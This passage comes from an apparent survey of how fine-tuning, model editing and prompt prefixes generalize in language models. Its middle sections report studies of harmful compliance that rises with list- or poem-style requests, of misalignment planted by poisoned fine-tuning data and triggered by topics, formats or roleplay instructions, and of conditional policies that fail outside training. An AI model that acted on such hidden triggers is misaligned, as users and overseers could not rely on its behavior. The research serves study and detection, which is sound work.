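The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of examples with code to fine-tune on them, or the trained weights of a LoRA adapter. Measuring all of these in bits makes them comparable. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

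Some of the programs they found were tiny. On the same kind of school math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. Their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues is that a good score can take very little information even if the best possible score takes a great deal, so the hypothesis has to be stated for a specific score.

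Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training showed that pretraining made much higher scores possible, and that post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach them. With randomly initialized weights, the best score found for Olmo3-7B was 1.1%. With the pretrained weights it was 67.6%, but this took a program of about five million bits. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its plateau, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped either model.

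Part of that drop may come from the post-training data of both models, which included training examples for the two main test tasks. The lengths are only upper bounds, since nobody can compute the shortest program.

The larger limitation for reach is how the measure is defined. The score is an average over one fixed set of inputs, so a 545-byte program that solves school math problems might do anything on a legal question. The measure also can't distinguish between the rules that fit the developer's 20 medical examples, because all of those rules are short.

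### How much of alignment is restyling

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the part of alignment that only changes the choice of words. They took the pretrained Llama 2 and trained only its output layer, the matrix that scores each possible next token, to match the token probabilities of the finished chat model. The layers that combine information from different parts of the text did not change, so the model could learn to prefer different words but not to process the question differently.

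| Llama 2 7B | Harmful requests answered | Math problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on the LIMA examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Output layer only | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Full chat model | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The restyled model matched the chat model on safety. Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion versions, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. One bakery problem illustrates the shortfall in mathematics. The restyled model set out its work as the chat model did and correctly found the three costs, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

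Restyling can therefore reproduce Llama 2's refusals of plainly harmful requests. That doesn't prove that the original safety training worked by restyling, or that the reproduced refusals would withstand jailbreaks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to the method as a general test of superficiality. When they applied it to Olmo3-7B, it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a change to the output layer can extract it.

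A recent experiment supports the broader idea behind the hypothesis, that post-training mostly changes how a model uses information it already has, but it locates the change elsewhere. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six open models and their pretrained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes trained on the models' activations separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from every stage, the weights responsible were in the early layers, far from the output. On a different task, judging whether statements with negations were true, post-training corrected answers that several pretrained models had got wrong.

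### Safety that depends on style

A model that learns style so readily may also learn to associate a style with a kind of request. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (*When Style Breaks Safety*, 2025) noticed that many harmful test requests combine a dangerous topic with an innocent phrase such as "create a list of". Of the 36 models they tested, 32 complied more often when the request included the phrase than when it named only the topic.

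They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, which asked for a list in some versions and a poem in others. Every version weakened safety to some extent, and the list versions weakened it most overall. But compliance with harmful requests rose most sharply when the request used the same style as the training data. Training on a mix of styles weakened safety least. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a format only in harmless requests comes to treat that format as a sign that a request is harmless.

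The effect of safety examples also depended on their style. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 poem-style instructions raised its compliance with harmful requests for poems by 39 percentage points. Mixing in 50 safety examples in assorted styles reduced the increase to 17 points. Rewriting those 50 examples as requests for poems brought compliance slightly below its original level. The refusals in the assorted examples had carried over only partly to poems, even though asking for verse doesn't make a request less harmful.

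### Why a few examples leave the rule open

Any feature that all the examples share could become a condition for the behavior. Researchers call it *conditionalization* when a model learns to show a behavior mainly on inputs with such a feature. This can happen even when the labels are correct and there are many examples.

In Laubrock's training study, adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data made it better at judging whether a human or an AI wrote newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But it reversed the model's judgments of chat messages, and the model then tended to rate human messages as more likely to come from an AI. A probe trained only on the pretrained model's activations for news texts made the same mistake on the chats. The model had apparently learned from the labels to rely on a cue that indicates AI writing in news but human writing in casual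 messages.

The condition that triggers bad behavior can also be a topic. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard open-ended questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. As in other cases of emergent misalignment, the bad behavior spread well beyond recipes, though only in conversations about fish or the sea. Testing only general questions would have missed this and made it seem that the harmless recipes had diluted the effect of the poisonous ones.

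A second experiment used a format as the condition. The training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Under 0.4% of the trained model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when an instruction told it to write its answers as a Python string. In another test, a model trained on insecure code alone was then trained on 10,000 harmless conversations. This lowered the rate with the string format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

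Training runs on the same data can differ in which prompts trigger the trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, each paired with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with that instruction and seldom did without an instruction. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave that name and others gave it 90% of the time, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters often brought out the persona, so the trigger depended more on shared wording than on meaning. This is a clear case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

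Wanted behavior can become conditional in the same way. If all 20 medical examples are single short questions, the assistant might admit uncertainty in short exchanges but stop doing so in long ones. The developer could test for this by changing one shared feature at a time, first trying long medical conversations and then short questions on other topics.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found similar failures in leading models of late 2025, so the problem isn't limited to small datasets. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Some feature of the question evidently triggered a habit of contradicting the user, even though the model could do the sum. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior and each with its own patterns of wording and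 layout. A model can learn to treat those patterns as cues for when to use the behavior.

Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search that looks for failures, so their numbers don't measure how often users encounter them. But the failures persisted when they rephrased the prompts and sampled each one many times, with failure rates generally in the tens of percent. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, they traced many failures to specific patterns in that data.

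### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, constructed an extreme case. Each multiple-choice science question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They first fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 sample answers in the voices of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The trained model began about half its answers as Alice and half as Bob.

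They then applied *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens answers that earn a reward. They used only questions with label A and rewarded correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Training under label B had the opposite result. The two sets of questions differed only in the label, so the model had not lost any knowledge of science.

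A simple calculation explains why. Treat the model as a weighted mixture of fixed *policies*, or ways of responding:

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), with wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and wᵢ the share of responses that come from policy i. If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i on the training questions and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, training changes ηᵢ at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Alice's average reward under label A is above r̄, so her share grows and Bob's shrinks. The rate does not depend on how either policy behaves under label B.

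One experiment used 20 policies, each answering under three of six labels. Training on three labels brought accuracy under the other three to zero. In a version with years as labels, the researchers trained the model first on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026. Each round fixed the answers for the year it covered, but accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe the construction as artificial. They put the conditional policies into the model beforehand, and neither Alice nor Bob answers under both labels. An ordinary model would presumably also contain a policy that ignores the label, and training under label A would reward that policy as much as it rewards Alice. The demonstration therefore shows that a model can do well in training and fail completely elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

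The calculation also applies to such ties. When two policies earn the same top reward, the one with the larger initial share increases its lead throughout training. If the same holds for fine-tuning on examples, the medical developer's assistant would tend toward whichever rule it was already more likely to follow, and she can't tell from her data which rule that is.

### Traces of narrow training

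Conditional behavior is hard to find by asking questions, because a tester has to guess the condition. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning can help. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of random web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. This difference reflected the training data even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the difference translated into tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference back as a steering vector, models often wrote text resembling their training data.

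An AI agent used these activation results to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. When it could also ask the models five questions, it identified the general purpose of 91% of them. An agent without the activation results identified 39%, even with 50 questions.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can predict the documents slightly better by always representing "baking", even where it is irrelevant. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the difference and replaced it with the same part of the original model's activations. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text.

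The topic of the fine-tuning data affects the model's activations even on unrelated text, but this is not evidence that the model's behavior changes in more than a few contexts.

Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces considerably. Even one web document for every ten training documents made a clear difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify what the models had been trained for. The mixing also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the intended facts noticeably less well, but it had a much smaller effect on two other small models. Using fewer training documents also weakened the traces, but again the models learned the facts less well.

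Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Researchers often use narrowly trained models as stand-ins for models with ordinary post-training. Minder and colleagues warn that methods that work on these stand-ins may rely on a signal that models with ordinary post-training lack.

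## Does editing a stored fact change what follows from it?

Model editing needs only one sentence and a new answer, which is even less data than fine-tuning needs. How far an edit generalizes is also easier to test for facts than for behaviors, because logic determines some of what should follow from a fact. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a brother, that brother should now have Prince as a sibling. A *ripple effect* is a change to another fact that should follow from an edit. In the best-known tests, edited models gave the new fact correctly but missed many of its ripple effects. People often cite these tests as evidence that small edits are shallow.

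### Where a model looks up a fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced which of these parts matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model tended to no longer give the right answer. They ran the noisy prompt again with one activation restored to its original value, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

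Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect went through the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts look up facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

### Rewriting one entry in a memory

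The feed-forward part ends with a weight matrix W, which turns a list of numbers k into another list, Wk. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory. The *key* k identifies the subject, and the *value* Wk carries what the model recalls about it. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), rewrites one entry in three steps:

1. It computes the subject's key by averaging over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
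2. It searches for a value v that makes the new answer likely when v replaces the layer's output. The search penalizes any change in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so the Space Needle should remain a tower.
3. It changes W so that the key now gives v exactly, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and its inverse shifts the update away from directions that many other facts share.

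A small example makes the spread of an edit easy to follow. Leave out C, and let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The key is k = (1, 0) and the new value is v = (0, 1). The formula becomes

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

and gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It also sends (0.6, 0.8), which W used to leave alone, to (0, 1.4). The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). For any key q, the output changes by (k·q)(v − Wk), so the edit affects other keys in proportion to their overlap with k.

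This formula does not account for logical consequence. Suppose (1, 0) is the key for the Space Needle, which the edit moves to Paris. If (0.6, 0.8) is the key for another tower in Seattle, that tower also moves partway to Paris, although it should stay in Seattle. If (0, 1) is the key for the restaurant at the top of the Space Needle, the restaurant remains in Seattle. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that an edit works in only one direction. Moving the Space Needle to Paris changes what the model recalls about the Space Needle, but not what it recalls about Paris.

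### Editing thousands of facts

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its update to a layer as

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values. K₀ contains the keys of facts that should stay the same, usually a sample of 100,000 from Wikipedia. The result is a compromise between errors on the new facts and errors on the old ones, and over many rounds of editing the errors on old facts accumulate.

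AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a constraint. Before adding the update to W, it multiplies the update by a matrix P that removes every component the preserved keys use. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the outputs for the preserved facts do not change. In practice, the preserved keys use almost every direction at least slightly, and the method treats the directions they use least as free.

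After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the edited sentences and 94.2% of their paraphrases. MEMIT did so for 65.7% and 64.7%. On the older model GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6% on the edited sentences, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends on the model.

The constraint limits spillover but doesn't help the edit extend to the facts that follow from it. In the two-dimensional example, protecting the key (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), for the update. The edit can still send (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it now sends (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), so protecting one key disturbs another. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for the update. But if a fact that should change is among the 100,000 preserved ones, the constraint preserves it too.

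### Six tests of ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called RippleEdits. The paper reports about 5,000 edits, but its breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 recent true facts, 1,000 false ones about random subjects and 1,000 false ones about popular subjects. Each edit comes with roughly 20 to 27 questions of six kinds. In the paper's running example, the edit gives Prince a fictitious brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

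| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now counts, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe now counts, because this is Prince's full name |
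| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity measure spillover, and the other four tests measure reach, so an average over all six mixes the two. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model could recall before the edit, so failed edits and missing knowledge can't explain the wrong answers.

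The tests covered ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to compute the weight change. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. Models answered at least 86.8% of alias questions correctly in every setting. But on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored only 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of composition. It also scored 37.6% on relation specificity, so an edit to one fact about a person often damaged unrelated facts about the same person. The edits failed to change some facts that should have changed and altered others that should not have, as one would expect if they follow overlapping keys.

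When an edited model failed a test, it usually avoided the question or gave a new wrong answer instead of repeating its old one. In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in about a fifth, avoided the question with a phrase such as "a mystery" in 45%, and gave another wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. Popular subjects were especially hard. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has many more connected facts to update.

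Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact before the question in a sentence starting with "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. One likely reason is that the model can use a sentence in its prompt whatever the question is about. An edit to what the model stores about Prince helps with a question about Paisley Park Records only if the model internally retrieves Prince before the edited layer.

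MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in the same year, tests *multi-hop* questions, which combine an edited fact with others. One example is which language people speak in the city where the Space Needle stands. The 2023 scores on both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest because they predate AlphaEdit and come from outdated models. But *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another group's 2025 finding that edited models still often fail multi-hop questions because they overfit to the edit. AlphaEdit also did worse than synthetic document fine-tuning in Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. A later section compares the two methods in detail.

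### Which consequences change

The overlap in the two-dimensional example concerns a single matrix. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a similar overlap in the model's weights more generally. The *gradient* of an answer's probability is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. For an edited fact with question q₁ and answer a₁, and a related fact with question q₂ and answer a₂, they compute

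GradSim = cos(∇P(a₁ | q₁), ∇P(a₂ | q₂))

A value near 1 suggests that the two facts depend on the same weights in the same way, so editing one should also change the other.

Qin and colleagues applied the editing methods ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B and tested them with questions from RippleEdits. The more similar the gradients for the edited fact and its consequence were, the more reliably the consequence changed, with correlations of up to 0.85. They found no significant relationship for questions whose answers should have stayed the same. They stress that the correlation does not establish causation. Their data also form two separate clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the clusters.

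The failures are at least as informative. In their example, an edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- The model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is *not* a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the fact and its negation are very similar.
- Asked which language he speaks, the model tends to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The wrong answer's gradient is closer to that of the edit than the right one's.
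- In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, an edit in one language seldom carries over to the other. The gradients for the two languages have almost nothing in common.

Qin and colleagues' abstract associates all three failures with low similarity, but the negated sentence fails because similarity is high, or at least when it is high. All three failures are still consistent with the edit affecting whatever shares weights with the fact, including things it should have left alone.

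Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, reached a similar view by studying spillover. They use "ripple effect" to mean unwanted damage, the opposite of Cohen and colleagues' usage. Edits mostly disturbed facts whose internal representations resembled that of the edited fact, even when the subjects had no known connection. The best existing method they tested severely damaged 16.51% of unrelated facts. Retraining the model on the worst-affected facts reduced the damage by 54.75%, but this requires a large collection of facts to check.

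### Scores that looked too good

RippleEdits starts from edits that succeeded, but later work suggests that edits succeed less often than usually reported. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers from Llama 2 7B. They made one edit at a time and asked the edited model the same question again. On average, the edits fixed 38.5% of the errors, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring method.

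Two features of the usual scoring account for most of the gap. One is *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to produce "Röntgen". The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. In a test of ROME on Llama 3 8B, 95.4% of answers were right when the output was cut off this way, but only 47.8% when the model stopped by itself. One edited model correctly named Röntgen as the first winner of the physics prize and then kept repeating his name. Another stated that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

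The average is low partly because it includes the method GRACE, which fixed only 1.2% of the errors, while ROME fixed 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Some failures also reflect how the model ends an answer rather than whether it has the fact. A model that repeats the right name has evidently learned something, even if its answer wouldn't satisfy any user.

Making 1,000 edits one after another did much more harm. The average success rate fell to about 10%, and the rates for ROME and MEMIT fell almost to zero. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues designed for many successive edits. Liu and colleagues later made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 with nine methods, including AlphaEdit. They improved the older methods by modifying them to preserve the edits from earlier batches. On three of the four datasets, every method got Llama 3 8B to give the exact new answer in most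 cases, and usually in more than 90%. So the collapse after many edits isn't inherent in rewriting weights.

But Liu and colleagues also found that an edited model can score well and still fail in a more basic way. They edited models with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" (she was a French actress) and then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing with "is not English" and then asking what her mother language is. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer after being edited with AlphaEdit.

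| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

A model that had learned the fact should score high in the first column of results and low in the others. On most datasets, the edit apparently taught the model to say "English" after "Darrieux", whatever words came between. On Wiki-CounterFact, however, all nine methods gave the edited answer to only 4% to 8% of negated questions on this model, although the edits themselves also succeeded less often there. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that every method collapses on every dataset.

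Language models can make mistakes with negation even without editing, so this test alone might exaggerate the problem. A true-or-false test avoids that difficulty. After AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer for 86% of the Multi-CounterFact edits, but when asked whether the edited statement was true, it answered correctly only 31.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model may often have judged the statement by the fact it had stored before the edit.

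Liu and colleagues blame the objective, which rewards the new answer but includes no related example where that answer would be wrong. The medical developer's 20 examples also included no such case, so they fit more than one rule.

### When nobody knows what should follow

A benchmark can count a consequence as missed only if the consequence is clear, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that it often isn't. Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the edit gives no reason to prefer any of these. Similarly, an edit that moves the British prime minister out of 10 Downing Street doesn't determine the new address. The consequences of more drastic edits are even less clear. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought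 back cheese and reported it as rock, or they might not have. Philosophers have studied for decades how to revise beliefs, without agreeing on a general answer.

Even when a new fact is true, it can be unclear how much other beliefs should change. The answer depends on prior beliefs and on how reliable the source is, and an edit normally comes with neither a source nor evidence. For example, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but few people could say by how much.

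RippleEdits avoids much of this, though not all, because it uses simple rules and follows them for at most two steps, and half of its edits are true. In the example about Prince, his mother must stay the same when he gains a brother, but Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings share a mother. If the new brother already has a different mother on record, the model can be consistent only by dropping one fact or the other, or by treating the two as half-brothers.

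The objection makes low scores on far-fetched edits weaker evidence against editing methods, but it does not explain all of the methods' failures. Hase and colleagues built a test where the right answer is always defined. They trained a small language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database of facts, then calculated how an ideal reasoner with the same data would revise its probabilities after each edit. The edited model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal ones. The objection also doesn't apply to negation and true-or-false questions, because we can tell without a theory of belief revision that "is" and "is not" call for different answers.

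### Edits after further training

An edit that passes its tests may not survive later fine-tuning. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models, fine-tuned them on unrelated question-answering tasks and checked the edits again, in 254 combinations of model, method and data. Most edits weakened, but by very different amounts. The following results are for Llama 2 on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

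| Editing method | Number of edits | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 100 | LoRA | 86.0% | 76.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | LoRA | 93.3% | 58.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | LoRA | 93.2% | 50.5% |
| MEND | 1,000 | DoRA | 71.2% | 53.0% |

These percentages are overall success rates, which can hide edits that stop working if others start to work. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning erased 25.27% of the individual edits that had worked. Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate by an average of 38% relative to its starting level, compared with about 29% for LoRA and 30% for DoRA. There were exceptions, including one in which full fine-tuning raised MEMIT's success rate on GPT-2 XL by three percentage points.

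Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits fade faster because the method writes in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, which is also what limits their spillover. Later training can overwrite those directions without making the model worse at anything the training measures. Erasing an edit doesn't always restore the original fact. In one case, an edit changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

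Facts learned in pretraining generally survive later fine-tuning better than edited facts. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 that GPT-2 XL already knew. Editing reduced the model's recall of the original facts from 100% to around 80%, and four kinds of later fine-tuning barely lowered it further. Recall of the edited facts mostly fell more. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT faded the most in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning, while those made with MALMEN, which computes edits with a second trained network, lasted best overall. But when the fine-tuning data consisted of factual statements in the same format as the edits, ROME's edits survived better than any other method's.

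The two studies disagree about how to protect an edit. When Wen and Zhang froze the first 40 of the model's 48 layers, including the edited one, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. Cheng and colleagues report that training only the unedited layers harmed edits. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, 60.3% still worked after this training, compared with 90.6% after training all layers. But elsewhere they report that only 49% to 57% still worked after training all layers, with the same model, editing method, dataset and number of edits. Unless other settings differed, the choice of layers may have mattered little in their experiment, and Wen and Zhang's advice looks safer for now.

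### From facts to behavior

Behavioral edits may generalize better than edits to facts. ROME looks up a fact by the name of its subject, but "admit uncertainty when unsure" has no subject and should apply to any topic. Applying a behavior to a new situation also doesn't require a chain of inferences. An assistant that hedges on an obscure drug interaction has to do much the same on an obscure point of law, whereas a model with an edited fact has to combine it with other facts to reach a conclusion it has never seen. Bas and Novak found that steering works better for personality traits than for imitating Marie Curie, which also suggests that dispositions and facts respond differently to small changes.

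In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited ethical behavior directly. They treated a moral scenario as the subject of a fact and the model's action as the answer, then replaced the action with a kinder or more harmful one. In other edits, they kept the action and replaced the model's judgment of it. Their methods included ROME, fine-tuning of selected weights and a plain instruction in the prompt. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, ranges from everyday social norms to dilemmas without a clear answer.

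The edits changed the model's behavior in the chosen scenarios and also shifted its moral choices in scenarios they did not mention. The shifts went in both directions, and some kinds of moral judgment were easier to change than others. Locate-and-edit methods can therefore affect behavior broadly, even though they often fail to update what follows from an edited fact.

Huang and colleagues present the wider shift as a way to steer a model's morals in general, but their stated objective requires behavior outside the edited scenarios to stay unchanged. By that standard the shift is spillover, even when it makes the model kinder. To show reach, a study would need to state a rule in advance, such as "return money that isn't yours", and test the model on new scenarios where the rule applies and similar ones where it doesn't. A general drift toward approving or condemning things would fail this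 test, just as an edited model fails when it completes "is not" with "English".

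## How well does a prompt prefix hold its effect?

In Cohen and colleagues' tests, models worked out the consequences of a new fact better when the fact was stated in a sentence before the question than when it was edited into the weights. Such a sentence takes a minute to write and doesn't change the model. But because it sits at the start of the conversation, its effect on what the model writes may weaken as the conversation grows.

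### Instructions, examples and learned vectors

A written instruction, such as "Say so when you are unsure", describes the behavior a developer wants. Worked examples show that behavior in a few sample questions and answers, and the model continues the pattern. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Developers usually put both instructions and examples in the *system prompt*, text at the start of the conversation that users normally don't see.

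A prefix can consist of learned vectors instead of text. A *soft prompt* puts these vectors where the prompt's tokens would go, and training adjusts them until the model gives the desired answers. *Prefix-tuning* does this at every layer instead of only at the input. Both methods leave the model's weights fixed.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that a soft prompt can reproduce any written prompt, and prefix-tuning can reproduce any soft prompt, but not the reverse. When they tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. Varying a single learned vector gave at least 46,812. But more vectors don't always help. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, performance stopped improving at about 200 vectors for summarization and at 10 for turning tables into text.

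### What attention allows

The content of a prefix can reach later tokens only through attention. For each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of vectors, called *values*, that it computes from those tokens. Let t be this output without a prefix. If a prefix of one vector has the value v and takes a share λ of the attention, the output becomes

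t′ = λv + (1 − λ)t

The weights on all the other tokens shrink by the same factor, 1 − λ. Suppose a head gives three words of a question weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half the attention (λ = 0.5). Those weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first word still gets twice as much attention as the second. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can only pull the head's output toward a fixed vector and cannot change how the head divides its attention among the user's words.

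Experiments on very small models tested the consequences. One model had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0% because the attention head still attended to the smallest digits first. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), with nothing in the input indicating which one to perform. A single learned prefix vector selected the right task with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two of these skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But prefixes scored at most 1% on a new task, counting how often each digit occurs, while a rank-1 LoRA update with the same number of trainable parameters reached 92%.

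*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the limit on attention is exact only within one layer. A prefix that shifts one layer's output changes the next layer's input, and so can change how that layer distributes its attention. Petrov and colleagues expect prompts to remain weaker than fine-tuning in deep models too, but most of their evidence comes from toy problems. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating a prompt as evidence about which kind of pretraining task the model faces. They show that, under this account, no prompt can adapt the model to some tasks, but training the weights can.

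*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that the limit on attention explains prefix-tuning's poor results. In its experiments, attention changed a lot even where prefix-tuning performed badly. Its analysis also implies that λ is small and the prefix is weak when the input is much longer than the prefix.

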